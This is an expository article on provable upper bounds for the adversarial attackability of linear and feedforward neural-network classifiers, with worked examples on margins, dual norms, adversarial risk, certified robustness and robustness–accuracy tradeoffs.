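# Upper bounds on how easily linear and feedforward neural-network classifiers can be attacked

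## What makes a classifier attackable, and what does an upper bound on attackability say?

A classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant. A feedforward neural network computes its scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation, to each entry.

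Linear and feedforward neural-network classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, show a photograph that an 18-layer image network correctly labels as a peacock. Three different changes to the pixels, each undetectable to the eye, make the same network label it a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster. Random noise of the same size is much less effective, so the attacker has to choose the direction of the change, usually by computing how the network's scores respond to each pixel.

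*Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) defines attackability as a classifier's worst-case misclassification risk under an attack of limited strength. An upper bound on attackability is a value that this risk provably cannot exceed. Stating such a bound requires specifying exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as an error.

### Margins and the attacker's budget

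The margin of an input is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer. Take a linear classifier with two classes, A and B, and inputs with two entries, and suppose that A's score minus B's score is

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5.$$

The input $x = (2, 1)$ belongs to class A, and its margin is $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$.

The attacker may replace $x$ by any $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. What a given budget allows depends on the norm. In the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length), a budget of 0.8 allows any point in a disc of radius 0.8 around $x$. The attacker's best move is directly opposite to the weight vector, by $(-0.48, -0.64)$, which lowers the margin by 4 and leaves it at 1. This is the lowest margin in the disc, so the classifier still outputs A at every point in it.

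In the maximum norm, the same budget lets the attacker change each entry independently by up to 0.8. The best move is now $(-0.8, -0.8)$, which lowers the margin by 5.6, to $-0.6$, and flips the answer to B. The square of allowed points contains the disc, and its corners are at a Euclidean distance of 1.13 from $x$. Equal values of $\varepsilon$ in different norms therefore describe attackers of different strength.

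### Adversarial risk, on the sample and beyond it

Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is, and let $D$ be the distribution of inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$. The adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss when the attacker replaces every input by the worst one within the budget:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

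On a training sample of $n$ examples the same quantity becomes an average:

$$\widehat R_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x'),y_i\big).$$

The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or that the attacker can make it get wrong. At $\varepsilon = 0$, both formulas reduce to ordinary risk, $R_0$ and $\widehat R_0$.

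Both formulas compare the classifier's answer on $x'$ with the label of the original $x$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found two alternatives in the literature. One compares the answer on $x'$ with the classifier's answer on $x$, and the other, which they prefer, compares it with the true label of $x'$. All three agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and no change within the budget alters the true class, which is reasonable to assume for images and tiny budgets.

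In other settings, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output yes only if certain bits of a 100-bit string are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 30 bits and the learned rule requires all 100 to be 1. To change the learned rule's output on a random string, an attacker must switch on about 50 bits. To make the output wrong for the new string, the attacker only has to switch on the bits that are 0 among the 30, which is about 15. The correct output is then yes, but the learned rule still outputs no.

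A classifier can have low adversarial risk on the training sample but high adversarial risk on the distribution, because training fits it to the sample. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier returns the stored label anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of a training example and answers A everywhere else. If training examples of different classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, its adversarial risk on the sample is zero. But if new inputs seldom fall near training examples and the two classes are equally common, it misclassifies nearly half of the new inputs even without an attack.

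Real networks show a milder form of this. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked versions of its examples. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter plot accuracy under attack during this training and find a large gap between training and test data, whereas ordinary training leaves a small one. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a related effect, robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss on the training set while performance under attack on test data gets worse.

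Classifiers are attackable partly because their training data contain too little information to learn a robust one. Mądry and Kolter cite a distribution in $d$ dimensions for which one example is enough to learn a classifier with over 99% ordinary accuracy, while a classifier that beats chance under attack needs many more. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives a ratio of order $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ between the two sample sizes in a model of this kind, for attacks in the maximum norm. Roughly, one example points closely enough towards the centre of its class for ordinary accuracy, but the estimate is slightly off in every entry, and an attacker can exploit all those small errors at once.

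The difference $R_\varepsilon(f) - \widehat R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the robust generalisation gap. Experimenters usually report it as accuracy under attack on the training set minus accuracy under attack on the test set, as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) does. With the 0–1 loss, this would estimate the same gap if the attack always found the worst input. When the attack misses some of these inputs, the reported gap can be too large or too small.

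### Attacks give lower bounds and proofs give upper bounds

Finding the exact maximum in these formulas is generally infeasible for networks. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks when the budget is a norm ball. An attack searches for a bad $x'$ within the budget, so the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes measured adversarial risk as biased downwards. The bias can be severe. One image defence that kept 75% accuracy under its original test fell to 0% under the paper's stronger attack.

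A proof works from the other side. It covers every $x'$ within the budget, including those that no search has tried, usually by enlarging the set of possible outputs to one that is easier to handle. The enlarged set may contain outputs that no real input produces, and the bound then exceeds the truth. For each example, then,

$$\text{loss found by an attack} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{bound from a proof}.$$

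The width of this bracket depends heavily on the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 of the pixel range. They trained the first adversarially, and it classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, so its adversarial risk on those images is at least 27.59%. Their verification software could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each, which leaves an upper bound near 100%. They trained the second network to suit the verifier, and it classified 68.39% of the images correctly under attack. For 65.08% of the images, the verifier certified the network's answer, proving that it was right and that no change within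 the budget could flip it. The second network's adversarial risk is therefore between 31.61% and 34.92%.

The first network may well be less attackable than the second, and the attack results tend to support this, but only the second has a useful guarantee. A high upper bound is weak evidence that a classifier is easy to attack, since the bound may be high only because the proof is weak. A bound above the loss's maximum value is vacuous because it would hold for any classifier.

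Papers often report these results as accuracies, which turns upper bounds into lower bounds and vice versa. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), an attack yields an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is equivalent to a lower bound on adversarial risk. Attack success rate is a different measure because it includes only inputs that the classifier got right without an attack. If accuracy is 80% without an attack and 60% with one, the success rate is 25% and the measured adversarial risk is 40%.

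### A ceiling for the attacker or a ceiling for the defender

In this literature, "upper bound" can also refer to a limit on robustness, which is nearly the opposite of a limit on attackability. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives upper bounds on how large a change a classifier can withstand. These bounds apply to every classifier on data from a certain kind of smooth random process, so no model can exceed them on such data. An upper bound on attackability instead reassures the owner of a particular model by limiting how easily that model can be attacked.

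Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are strings of 10,000 random bits and a classifier, of any design, that is wrong on 1% of them. An attacker who can change about 117 bits in each string can raise the error to 50%, and changing about 234 bits is enough to raise it to 99%. This follows because, among all sets of strings of a given size, a ball (all strings within some number of bit changes of a centre) has the neighbourhood that grows most slowly, and even a ball containing 1% of the strings is within about 117 changes of half of them. The result doesn't apply to a classifier that is never wrong, because under their definition it has no errors towards which an attacker could push an input.

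This is a lower bound on adversarial risk that holds for all classifiers. Despite the word "robustness" in its title, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) also seeks lower bounds on adversarial risk that hold regardless of the model's architecture. An upper bound on any classifier's adversarial risk can't be below such a lower bound. For example, if the attacker can make 117 changes, nobody can prove that a classifier with 1% ordinary error on those random strings has an adversarial risk of at most 40%.

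### The norms that measure a classifier's sensitivity

To bound the attacker's effect one needs to know how strongly a change in the input can move the scores. For a single weighted sum the dual norm gives the answer. It is the largest change in the sum per unit of input change, and it depends on the norm of the budget. For the weights $w = (3, 4)$ from the example above:

| Norm of the budget | Best use of one unit of budget | Dual norm of $w$ |
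|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | Change both entries by 1 | 1-norm: $3 + 4 = 7$ |
| 2-norm | Move along $w$ | 2-norm: $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ |
| 1-norm (sum of absolute changes) | Change only the entry with the largest weight | Maximum norm: 4 |

Bastounis and colleagues derive from Hölder's inequality the general rule that a budget in the $p$-norm is multiplied by the $q$-norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The first two rows account for the example, in which a budget of 0.8 reduced the classifier's margin by $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$ in one norm and $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ in the other.

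A layer of a network has a whole matrix of weights. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

How much $A$ stretches a vector depends on the vector's direction. It stretches vectors along $(1, 1)$ the most, by a factor of $3\sqrt5 \approx 6.71$, and vectors along $(1, -1)$ the least, by a factor of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. These two factors are the singular values of $A$, and the larger one is its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 25} \approx 7.07$. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm.

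The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and $A$ has rank 2. Setting the smaller singular value to zero turns $A$ into the matrix with rows $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4.5, 4.5)$. This matrix has rank 1, since every output is a multiple of $(1, 3)$, but its spectral norm is still 6.71.

The Lipschitz constant extends the same idea to functions that are not linear. It is the largest value of the ratio $\|f(x) - f(x')\| / \|x - x'\|$ over all pairs of distinct inputs. When both lengths are measured in the 2-norm, the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by $A$ is the spectral norm of $A$. The activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the S-shaped sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4.

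A Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness when the classifier's margin is large enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) considers the differences between the correct class's score and each rival's. If every difference has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and exceeds $L\varepsilon$ at $x$, no change to $x$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ can change the predicted class. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) had earlier used this relation to certify large networks. The weakness of this guarantee is that $L$ depends on the worst pair of inputs anywhere, which may be far from any real data. Zhao warns that such global constants are often much too loose.

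### The three parts of a bound

The adversarial risk on the whole distribution splits into three pieces:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \underbrace{\widehat R_0(f)}_{\text{clean training loss}} + \underbrace{\widehat R_\varepsilon(f) - \widehat R_0(f)}_{\text{what the attacker adds}} + \underbrace{R_\varepsilon(f) - \widehat R_\varepsilon(f)}_{\text{finite-sample penalty}}.$$

This is an identity, so we have made no assumptions yet. Anyone with the training data can compute the first piece. Deriving a bound means finding upper limits for the second and third.

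Yang and colleagues do this for linear classifiers and feedforward networks that give each input several labels at once. In the linear case the classifier outputs $xW$, with $W$ a weight matrix, and the loss is the distance $\|y - xW\|_2$. If the attacker adds $r$ to the input, with $\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|y - (x + r)W\|_2 \;\le\; \|y - xW\|_2 + \|rW\|_2 \;\le\; \|y - xW\|_2 + \|W\|_2\,\varepsilon,$$

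where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The attacker's part is thus at most a norm times the budget. For a network, the product of the layers' spectral norms and the activations' Lipschitz constants replaces $\|W\|_2$. The published theorem uses the larger of $\|W\|_2$ and 1. The 1 probably comes from a distance in the proof that also counts changes to the labels. An attacker who leaves the labels alone gains nothing from it, so for this step it is a leftover of the method.

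The third part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and deriving it also requires Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, which measure how flexible a class of models is. It can be much larger than the other two parts. In the mildest case of the linear theorem, there is a single label, the weight matrix has rank 1 and spectral norm 1, and inputs have length at most 1. At 95% confidence with 10,000 training examples, the third part is then about 2.02. The loss can never exceed $2 + \varepsilon$ in this setting, and the attacker's part contributes $\varepsilon$, so the bound is vacuous even if the classifier fits its training data perfectly. With a million examples, the third part would fall to about 0.2.

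Other papers arrive at similar splits by different methods. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) still uses a weight norm and the budget, but its finite-sample part depends on how much information the learning procedure retains about its data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that adversarial excess risk is comparable to ordinary excess risk plus a term for susceptibility near the decision boundary.

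In the theorems of Yang and colleagues, the spectral norm appears in both the attacker's part of the bound and the finite-sample penalty, while rank appears only in the penalty. Their bound therefore supports the idea that low rank helps a model learn from limited data, but gives no reason to expect that low rank makes a training example harder to flip.

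## How easily can a linear classifier be flipped?

For a linear classifier, the worst change to an input has a simple formula, so the classifier's adversarial risk can be calculated exactly. This calculation shows which properties of the model matter and how much precision a bound loses when it replaces the exact formula with a coarser one.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A linear classifier for two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, outputs the sign of $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The margin of an example is $y\,s(x)$, and the decision boundary is the set of points where $s(x) = 0$.

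An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. By the definition of the dual norm $\|w\|_*$, this change is at most $\|w\|_*\|\delta\|$. To reach the boundary the attacker has to cancel the whole score, which requires $\|w\|_*\|\delta\| \ge |w \cdot x + b|$. Some direction always achieves equality, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is exactly

$$\operatorname{dist}(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

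Zhao gives this formula for every $p$-norm. In the 2-norm, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is parallel to $w$, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives it as $-\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$. In the maximum norm, the attacker changes every entry by the same amount, each in the direction that moves $w \cdot x + b$ toward zero.

The earlier example had $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (2, 1)$, with a score of 5. Its distance to the boundary is $5/5 = 1$ in the 2-norm and $5/7 \approx 0.71$ in the maximum norm. A budget of 0.8 lies between these two distances, so it flipped the answer in the maximum norm but not in the 2-norm.

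### Exact adversarial risk and exact hinge loss

Within a budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker can lower the margin to $y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and no further. If a tie counts as an error, the adversarial risk for the 0–1 loss is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon = \Pr\big[\,y(w \cdot x + b) \le \varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\big].$$

The same step works for any loss that never rises as the margin grows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use it to replace the search for the worst perturbation by a single evaluation of the loss at the lowered margin. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, which support vector machines use, the worst case is

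$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \max\big(0,\ 1 - y(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b)\big) = \max\big(0,\ 1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives the perturbation that attains this maximum in any norm. In the two-entry example, the margin is 5 and the hinge loss is 0 without an attack. The strongest attack with a maximum-norm budget of 0.8 lowers the margin to $-0.6$ and raises the loss to 1.6. With the same budget in the 2-norm, the strongest attack lowers the margin only to 1, and the loss stays at 0.

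With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can thus increase the hinge loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The increase is exactly this large if the margin was 1 or less before the attack. If the margin was above $1 + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$, the loss doesn't increase at all, so a bound that adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for every example overstates the increase in loss.

### The norm matters only relative to the margin

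Doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every score and the dual norm of $w$, so every input's distance to the boundary stays the same. The classifier gives the same answer on every input, attacked or not, so its adversarial 0–1 risk doesn't change.

Rescaling the weights does change the hinge loss, even though the decision rule stays the same. In the example with the maximum-norm budget, the loss rises from 1.6 to 2.2 if the weights double and falls to 1.3 if they halve. A weight norm, or a bound that depends on one, therefore indicates how easily a classifier can be attacked only if something else fixes the scale of the scores.

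A common way to fix the scale of the weights $w$ is to require a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Each example then lies at least $1/\|w\|_*$ from the boundary, so the smallest dual norm $\|w\|_*$ gives the largest guaranteed distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) revisits the result, which it credits to Ben-Tal and colleagues, that the most robust linear classifier on linearly separable data is the one with the smallest dual norm under this constraint.

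Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that the norm can be misleading without such a constraint. If some linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training example, adversarial training with the logistic loss makes the norm of the weights grow towards infinity, because larger scores always lower the loss. The direction of the weights converges, and for a classifier with $b = 0$ the direction alone determines accuracy under attack, so late in training the norm can keep growing while attackability hardly changes.

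Support vector machines penalise the norm and the hinge loss together. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is equivalent to training against a certain kind of attacker. In the notation used here, the formula in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) rests on the identity

$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le \lambda}\ \sum_i \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\big) = \lambda\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(0, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big).$$

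It holds whenever at least one example has a margin of 1 or less, because the attacker can then use the whole budget on that example. This attacker has one budget $\lambda$ for the entire training set. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ for each of $n$ examples has $n\varepsilon$ in total, so a norm penalty that protects against the first attacker may give little protection against the second attacker.

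### A worked example in 100 dimensions

Suppose inputs have 100 coordinates and two classes, A and B, are equally common. Each coordinate has mean 0.2 in class A and $-0.2$ in class B, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The classifier gives every coordinate a weight of 1, adds them up, and outputs A if the sum is positive.

For an input from class A, the sum has mean $100 \times 0.2 = 20$. The variances add up to 100, so the standard deviation is 10. The classifier errs when the sum falls below zero, which is two standard deviations below the mean. This happens with probability $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. By symmetry, the error rate for class B is the same.

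Now the attacker gets a maximum-norm budget $\varepsilon$. The dual norm is the 1-norm of the weights, which is 100, so the attacker can lower the sum by $100\varepsilon$. The noise stays the same, and the error becomes

$$R_\varepsilon = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{20 - 100\varepsilon}{10}\right).$$

| Maximum-norm budget | Mean of the sum for class A, after the attack | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $\Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%$ |
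| 0.1 | 10 | $\Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%$ |
| 0.2 | 0 | $\Phi(0) = 50\%$ |
| 0.3 | $-10$ | $\Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$ |

This is a special case of a formula by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi that covers any linear classifier, any $p$-norm budget and correlated noise. Doubling all the weights would double the 20, the 100 and the 10 but leave every error in the table unchanged.

A budget of 0.1 is only a tenth of the noise in each coordinate. It does so much damage because the attacker's 100 small changes all push the sum the same way. If each coordinate instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the error would stay at about 2.3%. With 10,000 coordinates instead of 100, the error would jump from almost 0 to almost 100% as the budget passed 0.2.

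*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) separates the inputs that a classifier gets wrong without an attack from those that it gets wrong only under attack. At a budget of 0.1, the first group makes up 2.3% of all inputs and the second 13.6%. The attack therefore succeeds on $13.6/97.7 \approx 13.9\%$ of the inputs that the classifier would otherwise get right.

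### Could a better classifier do better on this data?

At a budget of 0.1, no classifier can have an error rate below 15.9% under attack. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) gives the argument, which uses one simple attack. The attacker subtracts 0.1 from every coordinate of class A inputs and adds 0.1 to every coordinate of class B inputs. The attacked data then have the same distribution as unattacked data with means of $\pm 0.1$. The lowest possible error rate on such data is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 15.9%, and the equal-weight classifier achieves it.

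*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for 2-norm attacks on two Gaussian classes with equal, uncorrelated noise. If the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance from each mean to the midpoint between them, a linear rule has the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, including deep networks. Its adversarial risk equals the ordinary error it would have if each mean were $\varepsilon$ closer to that midpoint. In the worked example, each mean has a 2-norm of $0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$, so a 2-norm budget of 1 also gives $\Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%$.

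At a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, though, the equal-weight classifier does worse than one that always answers A. The constant classifier is wrong half the time whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 50%, compared with 84.1% for the equal-weight classifier. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) finds the best weights against maximum-norm attacks on two Gaussian classes. With unit noise, each weight is the coordinate's mean moved towards zero by $\varepsilon$, or zero if the mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$. In the example, every weight is zero once the budget reaches 0.2.

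The equal-weight classifier is the best choice both with and without an attack budget of 0.1 because all coordinates are alike. Suppose instead that there are two coordinates, the first with means of $\pm 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 1. The second has means of $\pm 0.1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.05. For ordinary accuracy, the best weight is the mean divided by the variance, which gives 1 for the first coordinate and 40 for the second. This rule has an ordinary error of 1.3%, but an attack with a 2-norm budget of 0.1 raises it to about 33%. A rule that ignores the second coordinate has an ordinary error of 15.9%, which the same attack raises only to 18.4%.

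*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives the best compromise, with weights proportional to $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of one class, $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance matrix, and $\tau$ grows with the budget. Adding $\tau$ to every variance removes most of the advantage of a coordinate that is precise but easy to shift.

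Dobriban and colleagues find that when one class is rarer than the other, the best robust boundary lies closer to the rarer class's mean than the best ordinary boundary does. No single classifier therefore minimises both ordinary and robust error.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own score $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. To flip an input of class $y$ to class $j$, the attacker has to close the gap $s_y(x) - s_j(x)$. This gap is itself a linear function, with weights $w_y - w_j$, so the two-class formula applies to each rival in turn. The distance to the nearest flip for a correctly classified input is

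$$\min_{j \ne y}\ \frac{s_y(x) - s_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_*}.$$

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses the weight differences $w_y - w_j$ for general $p$-norms, and *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses them for support vector machines in the 2-norm. The adversarial risk is still exactly the probability that, for at least one rival class $j$, the true class $y$'s score minus $j$'s score is at most $\varepsilon\|w_y - w_j\|_*$.

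The class that takes the smallest budget to reach isn't always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose the second-highest class is 1 point behind the top class and its weight difference has a dual norm of 1, while a third class is 2 points behind with a dual norm of 8. Reaching the second class takes a budget of 1, but reaching the third takes only 0.25.

Many bounds replace the pairwise differences with the spectral norm of the whole weight matrix $W$, whose columns are the class weight vectors. The difference $w_y - w_j$ equals $W$ times a vector with one entry of 1, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so

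$$\|w_y - w_j\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,\|W\|_2.$$

The inequality is always true, but it can be very loose. For example, if $w_A = (10, 1)$ and $w_B = (10, -1)$, the difference is $(0, 2)$, so a unit change to the input moves the gap between the scores by at most 2. The spectral norm of $W$ is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, which gives a bound of 20. The spectral norm is this large because of the first coordinate, which changes both scores equally and so can't affect the decision.

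Subtracting the average weight vector from every class removes this shared part without changing any answer. In the example it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the bound becomes exactly 2. With many classes, the bound can still be loose after centring, because the spectral norm adds up the movement of all the scores while the attacker benefits from the movement of only two. Suppose 50 classes have weights close to a unit vector $v$ and another 50 have weights close to $-v$. No two weight vectors differ by much more than 2, but the spectral norm is about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the bound is about 14.

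A tighter shortcut is the largest distance between any two weight vectors, which *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) uses in its stability conditions. It ignores the part that all the weight vectors share and gives about 2 in the 100-class case. Adding a class can still increase this distance but never reduce it, even if the new class always scores too low for the prediction to flip to it easily. The whole-matrix norm makes more sense when an input can have several labels and the loss covers the entire output, as in the theorem by Yang and colleagues.

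The bound can become looser still if the attacker's budget is set in the maximum norm. The spectral norm measures changes in the 2-norm, so the bound needs an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ to cover the corners of the cube of allowed changes. With 100 coordinates this factor is 10, which is accurate if the weight vectors of two classes differ equally in every coordinate, but the true factor is 1 if they differ in only one.

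### How robust can an accurate linear classifier be?

The results so far show how much an attacker can do to a given classifier. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017) instead prove a limit on how robust any accurate linear classifier can be on given data. They measure robustness by $\rho(f)$, the average 2-norm distance from an input to the decision boundary.

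Suppose that no input is longer than $M$, that the two classes are equally common, and that $b = 0$. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the class means and $R_0(f)$ the ordinary error rate. Every linear classifier then satisfies

$$\rho(f) \le \tfrac12\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|_2 + 2M\,R_0(f).$$

If the class means are close together, a linear classifier can be accurate or robust but not both, however it was trained. The bound needs an error term because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust despite its errors. The general version of the theorem allows an intercept, which doubles the error term, and unequal class frequencies, which add another term.

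The proof starts from the distance formula, by which $\rho(f)$ is the average of $|s(x)|$ divided by $\|w\|_2$. On correctly classified inputs, $|s(x)|$ equals the margin $y\,s(x)$. On the others the margin is negative, and $|s(x)|$ exceeds it by $2|s(x)|$. Hence

$$\rho(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y\,s(x)]}{\|w\|_2} + \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|s(x)|\,\mathbf{1}\{f \text{ is wrong on } x\}\big]}{\|w\|_2}.$$

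The average margin in the first term is $\tfrac12\,w \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)$, because the score is linear and so its average over a class is the score of the class mean. This average margin is at most $\tfrac12\|w\|_2\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|_2$. In the second term, $|s(x)|$ is at most $M\|w\|_2$, which gives $2M R_0(f)$. The argument holds for any number of training examples and any method of choosing the weights.

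Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with tiny images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a faint constant $a$ to every pixel of the first class and subtract it from every pixel of the second. A linear classifier can't detect the orientation of the line, because the average image is the same for both classes apart from the faint constant. It can still classify perfectly by adding up the pixel values. For images of $2 \times 2$ pixels with $a = 0.05$, a change of length 0.1 is enough to flip this classifier. The theorem's limit is also 0.1, so no perfectly accurate linear classifier is more robust.

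A quadratic classifier can use the line's orientation. If the pixels are $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the left column and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the right, the product $(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$ is 1 for vertical lines and $-1$ for horizontal ones, because the faint constant cancels out. To flip the answer, an attacker has to bring one of the two differences to zero. The smallest change that does this alters two pixels by 0.5 each and has length $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, which is seven times the linear limit and enough to visibly alter the line.

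The corresponding theorem for quadratic classifiers $f(x) = x^\top A x$ replaces the class means with $C_A$ and $C_B$, the matrices of average products $x_i x_j$ in each class. For equally common classes and a classifier that makes no errors, the limit is

$$\rho(f) \le 2\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\,\|C_A - C_B\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}},$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}$ is the sum of the singular values, and $K \ge 1$ limits how far the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $A$ may differ in size. For the line images this comes to about 2.2, roughly three times the distance that the quadratic classifier achieves. A high limit only leaves room for robust classifiers and doesn't show that they exist.

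The paper's experiments on real images support this. Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 4s from 5s and to tell aeroplanes from cars in photographs. They scaled every image to length 1 and estimated the average change needed to flip the classifier's decision on a training image.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average change | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average change |
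|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Narrow Gaussian kernel (very flexible) | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The more flexible classifiers were more accurate and more robust on the digits, but flexibility hardly helped on the photographs. There, the quadratic classifier was slightly easier to flip than the linear one, although its theoretical limit, without the error term, was 0.87.

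The linear limit is also less sharp on these tasks than on the line images. Its first term, which depends on the class means, is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, fairly close to the measured 0.08 and 0.04. But the linear classifiers misclassified 4.8% and 14.5% of their training images, which adds 0.19 and 0.58 in the version with an intercept. This brings the full limit for the photographs to at least 0.64. The average distance from a training photograph to the nearest one of the other class is 0.39, so the limit rules out very little for the photographs.

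More recent theory supports the idea that flexible classifiers can escape limits of this kind. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, place no restriction on the shape of the boundary. They prove that a robust classifier's boundary then need not be further from the most accurate classifier's boundary than a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is regular enough.

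In the 100-dimensional example, the class means are 4 apart in the 2-norm, so the first term of the linear limit is 2. Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, but fewer than one in a million are longer than 14. If we ignore those, the theorem gives a limit of about $2 + 2 \times 14 \times 0.023 \approx 2.6$. The actual average distance to the boundary is 2.02, and a typical input has length 10.

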